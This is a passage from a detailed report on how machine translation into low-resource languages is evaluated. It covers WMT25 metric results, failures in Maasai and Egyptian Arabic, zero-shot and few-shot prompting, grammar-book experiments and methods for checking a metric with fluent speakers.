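| YiSi-1 | word similarity to the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | word similarity to the reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| TASER-Ref | reasoning model with a reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| BLEU | word overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | trained on ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
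| MetricX-25 | trained on ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4.1 | prompted language model | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| CometKiwi-22 | trained on ratings, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | looks only at the source text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Three simple baselines beat every trained metric on passages, which surprised the organisers because trained metrics had been stronger in recent years. The margin was small, with chrF scoring 0.554 and COMET-22 scoring 0.539. On whole systems, chrF led COMET-22 by 0.080, but the best language models beat both. CometKiwi-22 barely beat Sentinel-src, a control that can't distinguish good translations from bad ones because its input doesn't include the translation.

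Much of the trained metrics' weakness on whole systems came from systems that had been trained to score well on them. Some developers had used these metrics, or closely related ones, as the reward in training. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been trained this way, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and chrF stayed almost the same, which reduced chrF's lead from 0.080 to 0.016. The organisers suspect that longer passages, harder sources and a wider range of languages also contributed, but they haven't separated these causes.

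chrF has its own dependence, on the quality of the reference. Lavie and colleagues compared the language pairs where raters put the human translation alone in first place with those where it ranked low. Agreement with raters on whole systems was 0.15 lower for chrF where the references were poor, but 0.04 lower for COMET-22. Many language models judging without references did better there. This matters for low-resource languages in particular, since a reference like the Jinghpaw one in FLORES+, with its many omissions, will mislead chrF most.

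According to the conference site of WMT (2026), any references in the score-prediction task will be post-edited machine translations or machine output that software selected and reviewed. A high chrF in the 2026 results may therefore only show that two systems make the same choices. The task's baselines include chrF, BLEU, COMET-22 and YiSi-1 alongside newer language models such as GPT-5.6 Terra, and its test set includes Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian. *Pterodactyl* was entered in two versions, one of which uses a newer model for those three languages, because its developers could not tell in advance whether the newer model scored translations into them more accurately.

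Lavie and colleagues also estimated that two systems must differ by 2.8 points in chrF, or 3.0 in BLEU, for an 80% chance that human raters would find a significant difference in the same direction. A chrF difference is likely to be statistically significant from about 0.7 points, so a gain can be significant in chrF and still too small for human raters to confirm. When Meta replaced NLLB-200 with OMT-NLLB, scores on the closely related chrF++ fell for high-resource languages and rose for low-resource ones, both by less than 2.8 points. That threshold was itself estimated mostly from well-supported languages.

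### Missing the worst translations

An average can hide how a metric handles useless translations. Lavie and colleagues counted a translation as catastrophic if its first rater gave it less than 10 out of 100, then tested whether the automatic raters could find these cases. They scored each automatic rater by F1, which is high only if the rater flags most of the catastrophic translations and few others. For each rater, they picked the cut-off that worked best on the same data, which inflates the scores.

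| Rater | Bhojpuri | Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 78% | 98% |
| Polyic-3 (trained on ratings) | 67% | 81% |
| Claude 4 | 61% | 77% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 58% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 84% |
| chrF | 36% | 80% |
| COMET-22 | 30% | 79% |
| Sentinel-src | 18% | 76% |

In Bhojpuri, no automatic rater matched the second human, and chrF did far worse than its overall ranking suggests. Several language models, including Command A and Qwen3, scored from 19% to 28%, close to the control that ignores the translation. The high scores for Egyptian Arabic mean less, because so many translations were catastrophic that the control reached 76%.

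On average across Bhojpuri and the other languages, CometKiwi-22 was among the worst automatic raters at ranking translation systems and GPT-4.1 was among the best, but CometKiwi-22 was better at detecting catastrophic Bhojpuri output. A tester who needs to catch unusable output before it reaches patients should directly test how well a rater detects it.

### English to Maasai

The WMT25 results for Maasai are the clearest case in which both the evaluation and the translation systems failed. Kocmi and colleagues report ratings out of 100, where 0 meant "broken" and 33 meant "flawed". The best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 9.8, and the professional human translation scored 9.6. Claude 4 came next with 7.7, and the worst of the rated systems scored 0.5.

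The organisers used chrF++ alone to choose which systems people would rate. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first by chrF++, and human raters gave it 4.8. Gemini ranked only eighth by chrF++ among the 18 systems that people rated. Across those 18, rho between the chrF++ and human rankings is about 0.27. In Bhojpuri, where the organisers also chose systems by chrF++ alone, it is about 0.83.

The human ratings for Maasai are too doubtful to show that chrF++ fails in the language. All four raters in each language scored a fixed set of translations so that the organisers could measure their agreement, which was 0.85 for Bhojpuri and 0.17 for Maasai. The Maasai raters also spent less time on each passage (57 seconds, against 97 for Bhojpuri) and marked fewer errors (about 1.4 per passage, against 3.7). Lavie and colleagues found that raters often marked an entire Maasai passage as a single error.

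Low agreement doesn't by itself show that the raters were careless. Agreement was only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese, even though the scores for both languages look sensible. When nearly all translations are about equally good, raters differ mainly over small things and their scores hardly correlate. The same can happen when nearly all translations are terrible, and the Maasai raters may have been right that almost every translation they saw was unusable.

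But the raters scored the human translation as unusable too. The agency may not have found a qualified translator, the translator may have used a regional form or spelling that the raters rejected, or the raters may have had a standard that no translation of these difficult texts could meet. We can't tell which from the published scores. If the translation was bad, chrF++ measured how closely each system resembled a bad reference, so Shy-hunyuan-MT's first place isn't evidence of its quality. If the raters were wrong, we can't use the 4.8 they gave it to judge its quality either.

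The results still show that some systems failed at the task completely. Kocmi and colleagues observed that systems often wrote Swahili when asked for Maasai. Many Maasai people speak Swahili, but the two languages belong to different families, and a Swahili text is not a Maasai translation whatever score it gets. The results don't show that Gemini translates into Maasai as well as a professional, despite the top two lines of the table, or give a usable ranking of the systems. They give a clinic no evidence that any of these systems can write Maasai.

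### Egyptian Arabic, where the raters agreed

The Egyptian Arabic output had a similar problem, but the ratings did not. The organisers had asked for the Egyptian dialect, but systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used across the Arab world. Modern Standard Arabic has far more text online than the dialect does.

| Target language | Agreement between raters | Human translation | Best system | System ranked first automatically | Rho, automatic and human rankings |
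|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 0.85 | 92.6 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 0.83 |
| Maasai | 0.17 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 4.8 | 0.27 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 0.96 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 3.2 | −0.27 |

The columns for translations and systems give human scores, and the last column covers the 18 rated systems in each language. In Egyptian Arabic, the raters agreed almost perfectly and gave the human translation a high score, so their scores for the systems are credible. They gave less than 4 out of 100 to each of the four systems with the highest automatic scores. GPT-4.1, which they rated best, ranked tenth on automatic scores. Reversing the automatic ranking would have matched the human ranking slightly better.

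The automatic ranking for this pair combined five metrics, three trained on human ratings and two language models prompted to judge. CometKiwi, one of the trained metrics, doesn't take the target language as input. The metrics also compare meaning, and a faithful translation into Modern Standard Arabic has the same meaning as one into Egyptian Arabic. The prompts for the two language-model judges named the target language, but that wasn't enough to correct the ranking.

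When Kocmi and colleagues gave CometKiwi the untranslated English source as if it were the output, the source scored 0.23, compared with 0.55 for the reference translation. Metrics may therefore catch a complete failure to translate more easily than a switch to a closely related language. Tests of such cases are still rare, but *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) includes wrong-language and mixed-language text in a set designed to expose faults in metrics.

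Metrics that measure overlap with a dialect reference should give somewhat lower scores to output in the standard language. *AlexandriaX 2026* (2026), a competition for translating Arabic dialects, uses chrF++ and a form of BLEU based on word fragments, with separate scores for each dialect. But the varieties share so much vocabulary that chrF detected catastrophic Egyptian output only a little better than the control in the table above.

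### Checking which language came out

The most direct remedy is to run language identification software on the output before scoring it. Kocmi and colleagues used fastText and flagged a system in a given language if more than 10% of its passages appeared to be in the wrong language. They found six systems whose Marathi output was mixed with Hindi or mostly in Hindi, and six more whose Kannada output often contained the script used for Hindi.

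The check also raised false alarms. Thirteen systems failed it for Serbian in Latin script because fastText identified their output as Croatian or Bosnian. When the organisers converted the same output to Cyrillic, fastText identified it as Serbian. Closely related languages are the hardest to tell apart, and they are also where off-target output is likely. A tester can check the software by running it on the human references, because if it misidentifies those, it will also reject good translations.

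Alastruey and colleagues adjust their metrics with a language identifier, GlotLID, so that fluent output in the wrong language doesn't score highly. Without this adjustment, testers should at least report the share of output in the wrong language beside the quality score, because a system that writes good Maasai 70% of the time and Swahili the rest of the time needs a different response from one that always writes poor Maasai.

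An unreliable metric does more harm when it is also used to choose which systems people rate, because a system it undervalues may never get a human rating. WMT's organisers planned to have people rate every system in 2026.

### Ratings and metrics for more languages

The lack of human ratings is harder to fix. Meta's Met-BOUQuET collects human judgements of translation quality in 161 directions, so a tester can check any metric against human ratings in many languages that the WMT ratings don't cover. Alastruey and colleagues also built BLASER 3, a reference-free metric whose encoder was trained on a very wide range of languages. They report that it correlated with the Met-BOUQuET judgements several points better than previous metrics. It agreed best with human judgements at each resource level, although metrics in general did worse when the target was a low-resource language.

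One reason for caution is that the same team made the metric and the ratings used to evaluate it. Another is that the metric covers more than 1,600 languages as source languages, so it seems more promising for judging translations out of Maasai than into it, where systems have the most trouble.

*Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions* (Li, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested that year's metrics on SSA-MTE, a collection of 12,768 human scores for 11 language pairs between African languages and English, French or Portuguese. Most metrics had a rho below 0.4, and rho fell to about 0.1 from Portuguese into Emakhuwa. chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained entry, which is further evidence that training on ratings from other languages adds little here.

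Researchers have also trained a COMET-type metric, SSA-COMET, on human ratings of translations involving African languages. This directly addresses the lack of ratings, but whether the metric helps in a particular language still depends on which languages the raters covered and how much text in that language the underlying model was trained on. Agreement between the metric and human ratings in Swahili would be weak evidence of agreement in Maasai, for the same reason that translation quality in Swahili is weak evidence of translation quality in Maasai.

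Prompted language models are another option, and Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere chose one over xCOMET and MetricX for their WMT26 comparison. The WMT25 results support that choice for ranking systems in well-supported languages, but the Bhojpuri figures for catastrophic output don't support it as a general rule. These models can also mistake normal inflection for errors. When Kim and colleagues prompted one to check that names and terms stayed consistent through a document, it flagged ordinary case and gender endings as inconsistencies, and they had to discard the mildest errors it reported.

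### One set of medical translations, two answers

The choice of metric can decide whether a study finds a gap between high- and low-resource languages. Anyaegbuna and colleagues used two main tests to find out whether language models could translate patient information for US clinics. Their high-resource languages were Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese, and their low-resource languages were Tagalog and Haitian Creole.

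In one test, a model translated each text back into English, and LaBSE, a multilingual model that measures similarity in meaning, compared the result with the English original. The average score was 0.948 for high-resource languages and 0.952 for low-resource languages, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.066). In the other test, COMET compared the translations with professional ones. The average was 0.879 for high-resource languages and 0.837 for low-resource languages, a significant difference (p < 0.001).

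The study's abstract reports the LaBSE result and concludes that the models preserve medical meaning across resource levels. It omits the COMET result, which would support nearly the opposite conclusion. The two tests also differ in what they compare. The LaBSE test compares the original English with a translation back into English, so it doesn't directly measure the quality of the Tagalog or Haitian Creole that a patient would read. Awkward or ungrammatical text can still produce good English if the model translating it back can guess the intended meaning.

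LaBSE may also be too lenient to show a gap. The professional translations scored between 0.92 and 0.94 when Anyaegbuna and colleagues translated them back into English, below the models' average of 0.950. A test that scores professionals below the models probably favours literal translation. Retained English terms may also raise scores. Models kept 68% of the English medical terms in Tagalog, compared with 21% in Spanish. The study found no correlation between retention and LaBSE scores across the two low-resource languages combined (rho = 0.018), but the correlation was 0.189 in Tagalog, which was not statistically significant, and −0.380 in Haitian Creole.

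The COMET result isn't decisive either. COMET's training ratings probably include little or no Tagalog or Haitian Creole, so the 0.042 gap could partly reflect the metric's bias against unfamiliar languages. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the languages are equivalent. Tagalog and Haitian Creole speakers would need to read the translations to settle the matter.

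### Testing a metric on a small sample

A tester with access to a few fluent speakers can check whether a metric works in the language before relying on it. The test uses about 70 passages of the intended kind of text, each translated by four systems of clearly different quality. It should also include a human translation and, for some passages, a text in the neighbouring language that systems are most likely to write by mistake (Swahili for Maasai).

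Two people then rate all the translations independently, without knowing which is which. In WMT26, raters saw three translations of the same passage at once, which makes them easier to compare. If the human translation is rated near the bottom, or the raters disagree about which translations are usable, the test has the same fault as the Maasai one, and the tester should resolve that first. The cause may be a difference in dialect or spelling that a conversation can settle.

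For every two translations of the same passage, the tester then counts how often each metric scores the raters' preferred translation higher. Four systems give six pairs per passage, or about 420 in all. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a metric that agrees with the raters 59% of the time can't be distinguished from guessing. With 420 pairs, the margin is about 5 points, or somewhat more because pairs from the same passage aren't independent. The metric should also give the planted Swahili lower scores than any real attempt at Maasai.

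A tester can also compare the metrics with each other, which requires no human ratings. At WMT25, they agreed least in Bhojpuri, Maasai and Marathi. Strong disagreement means that at least some of the metrics are wrong, but close agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because several share the same underlying model. If none of them passes, the 70 rated passages are a better basis for choosing among the four systems than thousands of automatic scores.

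## Reading zero-shot and few-shot results

Claims about languages with little data often rest on "zero-shot" results, a term with two unrelated meanings. In older papers, it means that the model translated between two languages without having trained on parallel data for that pair. In papers on language models, it means that the prompt contained no example translations. A few-shot prompt includes a few examples, often five or eight, before the sentence to be translated.

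Neither meaning of "zero-shot" specifies how much of the language the model has seen. Asking ChatGPT for a French translation without giving examples is zero-shot prompting, but the model was trained on enormous amounts of French. Google's researchers use "zero-resource" for a language in which a model was trained on text but no translations, which is closer to the situation of most of the world's languages.

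| Term | What the model lacked | What it may still have had |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen pair | parallel data for that pair | millions of sentences pairing each language with English |
| Zero-resource language | any parallel data in the language | monolingual text in it and parallel data in its relatives |
| Zero-shot prompt | examples in the prompt | anything, including the test sentences |

### Pairs that Google's system had never seen

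Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained one encoder-decoder model on several language pairs and put a marker naming the target language before each source sentence. One version, trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, scored 21.62 BLEU when translating Portuguese into Spanish, a pair missing from its training data. A version trained on both language pairs in both directions scored 24.75.

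The older way to translate without direct data is bridging, which means translating into English first and then into the target language. For Portuguese and Spanish, bridging scored 30.91 and a model trained directly on the pair scored 31.50. Zero-shot translation scored about a fifth lower than bridging, even though the two languages are very similar. From Spanish to Japanese, in a larger model, zero-shot translation scored 9.14 and bridging scored 18.00.

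Zero-shot translation from Portuguese to Spanish depends on the model representing a Portuguese sentence much as it represents the English sentence with the same meaning, so that the part that learned to write Spanish from English can produce the translation. Johnson and colleagues found that this happened only some of the time. Many of the Portuguese-to-Spanish translations had internal representations far from those of the trained directions, and these translations tended to have lower BLEU scores (the correlation between distance and BLEU was −0.42).

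Zero-shot translation can be poor even between similar languages. A model trained only on English paired with Russian, Ukrainian and Belarusian scored 16.73 when translating Ukrainian into Russian, while a model that also had direct parallel data scored 30.53. Adding a small amount of direct data closed most of that gap.

These results are weak evidence about a language with almost no data. The model had trained on huge collections of Portuguese and Spanish sentences paired with English, and lacked only direct Portuguese-Spanish pairs. Johnson and colleagues state that the method can't work for a language the model has never seen. To translate Maasai into Spanish this way, a model must already have learned to read Maasai, and Portuguese scores can't show whether it has.

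Unseen pairs are common in practice. For a model trained only on pairs with English, 9,900 of the 10,100 translation directions in FLORES-101 are unseen. A Kenyan clinic translating from Swahili into Maasai would probably also be using an unseen pair, and should compare direct translation with translation through English.

### Leaving out one language's translations

Siddhant, Bapna and colleagues at Google later tested languages for which a model had no parallel data, in *Towards the Next 1000 Languages in Multilingual Machine Translation* (2022). They trained 15 models on public WMT data. Each model had parallel data between English and 14 languages, but only monolingual text in a fifteenth, which it learned from by filling in gaps in sentences.

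The model then translated the monolingual sentences into English and trained to produce the original sentences from those translations. This is called back-translation, and it teaches the model to write the language from real examples.

The table compares the BLEU scores with those of a model of the same size that trained on the parallel data of all 15 languages but no monolingual text:

| Held-out language | Monolingual sentences | Into English, with its parallel data | Into English, without | From English, with | From English, without |
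|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 4.6 million | 3.0 | 14.8 | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| Kazakh | 13.8 million | 11.2 | 12.8 | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| Chinese | 72 million | 17.7 | 16.9 | 24.6 | 21.2 |
| French | 161 million | 34.9 | 36.1 | 37.5 | 33.2 |
| German | 275 million | 33.2 | 35.9 | 26.4 | 26.7 |

Gujarati had only about 10,000 sentence pairs, and the model evidently learned far more from 4.6 million untranslated sentences. For French and Chinese, leaving out the parallel data lowered scores for translation from English by 3 to 4 points, and left them 8 to 10 points below separate models trained only on the one language pair.

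Removing the German translations does not make German a low-resource language, because languages without translations rarely have 275 million sentences of news and web text. Siddhant and colleagues tested the effect of having less monolingual text by cutting it from 25 million sentences to 100,000, in a model with parallel data for four other languages. The score for translation into English fell from 27.3 to 17.1 for German and from 14.4 to 5.8 for Hindi.

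Gujarati's score also depended on the data for other languages. Translation from Gujarati into English scored 14.7 when the model had parallel data for 14 languages, but 5.4 when it had parallel data for one language and only monolingual text for the other 14.

### From 15 languages to a thousand

In *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022), Bapna, Caswell and colleagues applied the method to languages that actually lack translations. They collected web text in 1,503 low-resource languages and trained on the 1,057 that had more than 25,000 sentences, together with 83 better-resourced languages. Parallel data covered 112 languages. The median language had about 43,000 sentences, less than 1% of what Gujarati had in the earlier experiment.

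Translators put 1,200 English sentences into 38 languages, and the team scored the model with chrF in both directions. Only one of the 38, Sorani Kurdish, had any parallel data in training, so the other 37 test zero-resource translation. The team continued training the model with large amounts of back-translated text for 30 of the languages. Most of these then scored above 40 into English and above 35 from English. The indigenous languages of the Americas did worse. K'iche', a Mayan language of Guatemala, scored 29.2 into English and 23.5 from English.

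Extending the model from 206 languages to more than a thousand raised the average score for translation from English by 5.3 points. More than half of that gain came from six languages for which the smaller model had no monolingual text. The other 32 gained about 2.9 points on average. Even this smaller gain was a surprise, because adding languages had reduced quality in the 2019 Google study, where languages competed for the model's capacity. Bapna and colleagues suggest that each new language probably resembled one already in the model and so helped it. The languages that gained least were languages of the Americas with few or no relatives in the training data.

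The remaining languages had no reference translations, so Bapna and colleagues translated English sentences into each language and back, then compared the result with the original. This gave a usable score for 630 languages. Of these, 147 scored at least 50, which was the lowest score among languages with parallel data. Bapna and colleagues warn that a high round-trip score may not mean high quality.

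Caswell and Bapna (2022), in *Unlocking Zero-Resource Machine Translation to Support New Languages in Google Translate*, interpreted the same scores more confidently, as showing that translation for several hundred languages was reaching high quality. Google added 24 languages to its public translator based on this work, though Caswell and Bapna acknowledged that translation quality for these languages still lagged far behind that for higher-resource languages. The evidence is good for about 38 languages and doubtful for about 600, and roughly 500 have no score.

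### Errors that the scores missed

Bapna and colleagues also asked people to rate translations from 0 to 6. Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based language, had one of the highest chrF scores, about 60, but raters marked 20% of its translations as nonsense or the wrong language, and native speakers confirmed that they were unusable. The Pidgin training text was mixed with other varieties of English, and the model reproduced the mixture. Its output shared so many character sequences with real Pidgin that the problem barely lowered its chrF.

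chrF was misleading in the opposite direction for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. People rated its translations from English very highly, but their chrF was only 22.1, lower than that of the other language's unusable translations.

A model that learns a language without translations also tends to confuse words that appear in similar contexts. From monolingual text, it can work out that a word names an animal, because the word appears in the same kinds of sentence as other animal names, but it can't work out which animal. When the correct English was "I believe a lion is stronger than a tiger", the model's translation from Akan had a hyena and an elephant, and its translation from Dhivehi had a lion and a "miniature crocodile". For about a quarter of the languages, the model translated "English language" as the name of the language it was writing in.

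Colours and times of day had the same problem. In one sentence translated from Sanskrit, "every night" became "in the morning". In a clinic's instructions, this mistake would change when a patient takes a medicine, and the sentence would still read well.

A single average can hide these mistakes because frequent words are easier to learn. When translating from Fulfulde, a West African language, the model produced 66% of the 125 most common English words that appeared in the references, but only 26% of those ranked between 2,000 and 8,000 in frequency. The rarer words include most of the vocabulary that distinguishes a medical leaflet from everyday conversation.

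### ChatGPT on 203 languages

Users can ask a language model to translate into any language, whether or not its developer trained it to translate that language. In *ChatGPT MT*, Robinson, Ogayo and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT translate the FLORES-200 sentences from English into 203 languages, with either zero or five examples in the prompt. They did not test translation into English because the English originals were probably in the model's training data. They compared the results with those of the largest version of NLLB-200.

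With five examples, ChatGPT beat NLLB on 47% of the high-resource languages but only 6% of the low-resource ones. A buyer who compared the two only on high-resource languages would have seen little difference and missed NLLB's advantage on nearly every low-resource language. Averaged over all the languages both systems covered, NLLB scored 11.9 chrF++ points higher than ChatGPT in its better setting.

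Robinson and colleagues also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on 20 of the languages. It scored 0.4 points higher than ChatGPT in French and 17.4 points higher in Swati, a language of southern Africa. Someone looking only at high-resource scores would have seen little reason to pay for the upgrade. GPT-4 still trailed NLLB by 19.2 points in Swati, though it led by 2.0 in French.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, reported a more favourable result, with GPT-4 ahead of NLLB in 40.91% of translation directions to and from English. Their comparison was easier for GPT-4 because they used a 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB, against 54.5 billion in the other study, and included translation into English, where GPT-4 may have seen the reference sentences. Even so, the results again varied by language family. GPT-4 beat NLLB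 by 40.64 to 38.47 BLEU when translating into Germanic languages, but lost by 13.70 to 21.99 when translating into the Atlantic-Congo languages of Africa.

These studies cover models from 2023, and newer models have closed part of the gap. In Meta's 2026 test on BOUQuET, the language model GPT-OSS 120B scored slightly higher than NLLB-200 when translating into low-resource languages and slightly lower when translating into extremely low-resource ones.

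### What examples in a prompt do

A few examples cost little to collect, so it would be convenient if they could make up for missing training data. In the ChatGPT study they added only 0.88 chrF++ points on average over the 203 languages, at nearly four times the price. The average hides several different effects, which a separate test on 12 languages makes visible. These are the scores for five of them:

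| Target language | No examples | One | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 71.3 | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| Swahili | 60.6 | 59.5 | 60.5 |
| Papiamento | 51.5 | 54.1 | 56.1 |
| Luo | 7.6 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Santali | 0.3 | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Few-shot examples made no difference in French or Swahili, which ChatGPT could already write. They helped in Papiamento, a Caribbean creole that takes most of its vocabulary from Portuguese and Spanish, probably by steering the model away from those two languages. They did not help in Luo, a Kenyan language that the model could barely write.

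The largest gain was in Santali, a language spoken in eastern India that has its own script. ChatGPT failed to produce the script without examples. With five examples it copied characters from the prompt, but Robinson and colleagues found the result incoherent. A reader who saw only the score could wrongly conclude that the examples had taught the model some Santali.

Across the FLORES languages, the share of ChatGPT's output in the requested language rose from 72% with no examples to 83% with five. NLLB reached 91%. The examples apparently did more to help ChatGPT respond in the right language than to improve its knowledge of that language.

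Zhu and colleagues examined the effect more closely with XGLM-7.5B, an older multilingual model from Meta. The score rose quickly up to eight examples, then levelled off, and usually fell with 32. Choosing examples whose sentences resembled the one to be translated worked no better than choosing them at random. Even choosing them by similarity to the correct translation, which a real user wouldn't have, brought no improvement.

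The form of the examples mattered much more. From German into English, eight ordinary examples gave a BLEU score of 37.37, pairs of single words 25.10, and pairs of whole documents 8.01. Examples with the wrong translation gave 0.00. Replacing the instruction with one about summarising hardly changed the score, as long as the examples were correct translations.

The examples thus showed the model what task to perform, and it relied on what it already knew to translate. That explains why similar examples were no better than random ones in a language the model knew well. Similar examples may still help in a language it doesn't know, because they could contain words it has never seen.

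Zhu and colleagues also report that examples from another language pair can work better for low-resource translation than examples from the same pair. They illustrate this with Chinese-to-English translation, using Russian–English examples. XGLM was weak in Chinese, but Chinese has vastly more text than Maasai, so we can infer little about Maasai from this finding.

### Ghanaian languages in 2026

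Moore, Owusu and colleagues (2026), in *Nsanku*, tested 19 language models on 43 Ghanaian languages with no examples in the prompt. They report that 42 of these languages had never appeared in a major translation benchmark. The sentences are Bible verses paired with English, and the run ended in January 2026. These are some of the averages over the 43 languages:

| Model | Rank | BLEU | chrF | Mean of the two |
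|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 24.60 | 29.16 | 26.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 22.46 | 27.28 | 24.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 21.15 | 25.24 | 23.20 |
| Kimi K2 | 4 | 16.48 | 25.25 | 20.87 |
| Gemma 2 9B, first entry | 11 | 7.90 | 20.76 | 14.33 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 15 | 6.78 | 19.35 | 13.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B, second entry | 18 | 5.52 | 18.93 | 12.23 |

The three proprietary models at the top are also strong in high-resource languages, which fits the ranking prediction. GPT-OSS 120B doesn't fit it, because it had the best high-resource score of the 16 systems in Meta's test but ranks below a much smaller Gemma model here.

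The two Gemma 2 9B entries help show how far to trust the ranking. Moore and colleagues list them as different revisions of the same model, and their means differ by 2.1 points. All the models ranked 11th to 18th fall within that range, so their order means little. The top three lead all of these models by at least 8.8 points, which is a much more reliable difference, but GPT-4.1 in third is only 2.3 points ahead of Kimi K2 in fourth.

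Moore and colleagues also measured each model's consistency by the spread of its scores across the 43 languages. No model was both strong and consistent. Each of the top five had scores that varied widely between languages, so a good average is a poor guide to quality in any one language. Some weak models counted as consistent because they scored poorly in nearly every language.

The ranking of the languages is harder to explain. Siwu has few speakers but the highest average over the 19 models, at 25.73. Twi, the best known of the 43 languages, is fifth at 21.82, and Nkonya is last at 11.65. Moore and colleagues suspect that the quality of each Bible translation influenced the scores. They also warn that some models may have trained on the verses, which would make a language look better supported than it is.

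Other gaps limit what we can conclude from the scores. Nobody rated the translations by hand. The paper does not state explicitly whether the models translated into English or out of it, and it gives both 200 and 300 as the number of sentences tested per language. If they translated into English, the scores would not show how well the models could produce the Siwu leaflets that a Ghanaian health service wants. Scripture is also a poor substitute for health information, as Moore and colleagues point out.

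At WMT26, human raters scored the strongest newer models highly in Armenian and Kazakh, but both languages have far more text than Siwu or Nkonya. WMT25 comes closest to a human evaluation of translation for very low-resource languages, and its raters found Gemini 2.5 Pro excellent in Bhojpuri but nearly useless in Maasai.

Specialised training also still competes well with prompting. In *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026) review five years of AmericasNLP, a yearly competition for the indigenous languages of the Americas. They conclude that fine-tuned versions of NLLB remain the strongest systems for translating into those languages. In 2025 only one team beat the organisers' fine-tuned NLLB, in one language, by 0.82 chrF++ points.

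### Learning from a grammar book

Many languages with almost no text online have a grammar written by a linguist. Some language models accept long prompts, so a user can include much of that book when asking for a translation. The best-known test of this approach is *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, by Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023).

"A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book" tests models on Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The models received material from a grammar, a word list and a set of example sentences with translations. Because a model could hardly have learned Kalamang in training, any skill had to come mostly from the prompt. For comparison, a person learned Kalamang from the same materials.

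| Translator | Kalamang to English (chrF) | English to Kalamang (chrF) |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Human learner | 51.6 | 57.0 |

The model's result is impressive for a language it had seen almost none of, but the comparison is with a human learner, a much lower standard than a fluent speaker. The model fell further short of the learner when translating into Kalamang (11.2 points) than when translating from it (6.9), though the English and Kalamang columns are not directly comparable because they are chrF scores.

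A grammar book contains explanations of the language and hundreds of translated example sentences, and the experiment didn't show which the model had used. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* Almost all of the improvement came from the example sentences, and the results were similar for Nepali and Guarani. An ordinary encoder-decoder model fine-tuned on the parallel sentences did about as well as the language model with the whole book.

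Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about Manchu, a nearly extinct language of north-eastern China. They gave a language model different combinations of dictionary entries, grammar explanations and retrieved examples, which are translated sentences that software selects for their similarity to the one being translated. They also tested the model on enciphered Manchu text, so that it couldn't rely on prior knowledge of the language. Good dictionaries and good examples helped a lot, and the grammar hardly helped.

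In the XGLM experiment, by contrast, similar examples were no better than random ones. This is probably because XGLM had already learned German, so the examples only had to show it the task. A model translating Manchu needs the words themselves, which a well-chosen example or dictionary entry supplies.

Someone with a small budget for a new language should therefore spend it on translated sentences and a dictionary before grammatical description. Speakers still need to check the output, since these results don't show that a model can write natural Kalamang or Manchu.

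### A close relative in the training data

Models are more likely to translate a low-resource language well when they have learned a similar language well. Siddhant and colleagues tested this by changing which four languages had parallel data. Romanian scored 29.9 into English when two of the four languages were similar and two were dissimilar, but 20.1 when all four were dissimilar. Kazakh's score fell from 9.9 to 5.9. They judged similarity by how an earlier multilingual translation model represented the languages internally, which didn't always match language families.

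GPT-4's results in the ChatGPT study also fit this condition. It beat NLLB in five of the 20 languages: French, Latvian, Romanian, Mesopotamian Arabic and Tok Pisin, an English-based creole. A user could not have predicted the results in Mesopotamian Arabic or Tok Pisin from the model's performance in Swati.

A variety's similarity to a much larger language can also make a bad result look good, as the Nigerian Pidgin ratings showed. For such varieties, speakers need to check the translations before anyone relies on a high chrF score.

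Belonging to the same language family does not guarantee similar scores or useful transfer either. Chumburung and Nkonya, both from the Guang group of Ghanaian languages, scored 23.06 and 11.65 in Nsanku. Carraro and colleagues built a system for Nheengatu, an Amazonian language related to Guarani. The underlying NLLB model already covered Guarani, and adding more Guarani data lowered the score by 0.26 points, a difference within the noise. Perhaps the system had already gained what it could from Guarani.

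### Translation into a well-known language

Most of the encouraging figures are for translation into English or another major language, and they shouldn't be assumed to hold in the reverse direction. When Bapna and colleagues enlarged their model from 1.5 billion to 6 billion parameters, the average score rose by 2.7 points for translation into English and fell by 1.0 for translation from English. Part of the fall came from the model copying its input instead of translating it.

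Carraro and colleagues saw a similar split in Nheengatu four years later. Doubling the size of their NLLB model raised scores for translation into Portuguese by 1.3 to 3.0 points on all three kinds of text they tested. Scores for translation into Nheengatu improved on sentences similar to the training data but not on legal text or speech. The larger model's results come from a single run, so these differences are only indicative.

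The source language also affects the score. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 13.70 BLEU translating into Atlantic-Congo languages from English, 10.42 from French and 7.60 from Chinese, with the same target languages and references each time. Someone translating from Chinese who relied on the English results would expect nearly twice the score they would get.

### Examples that match the text

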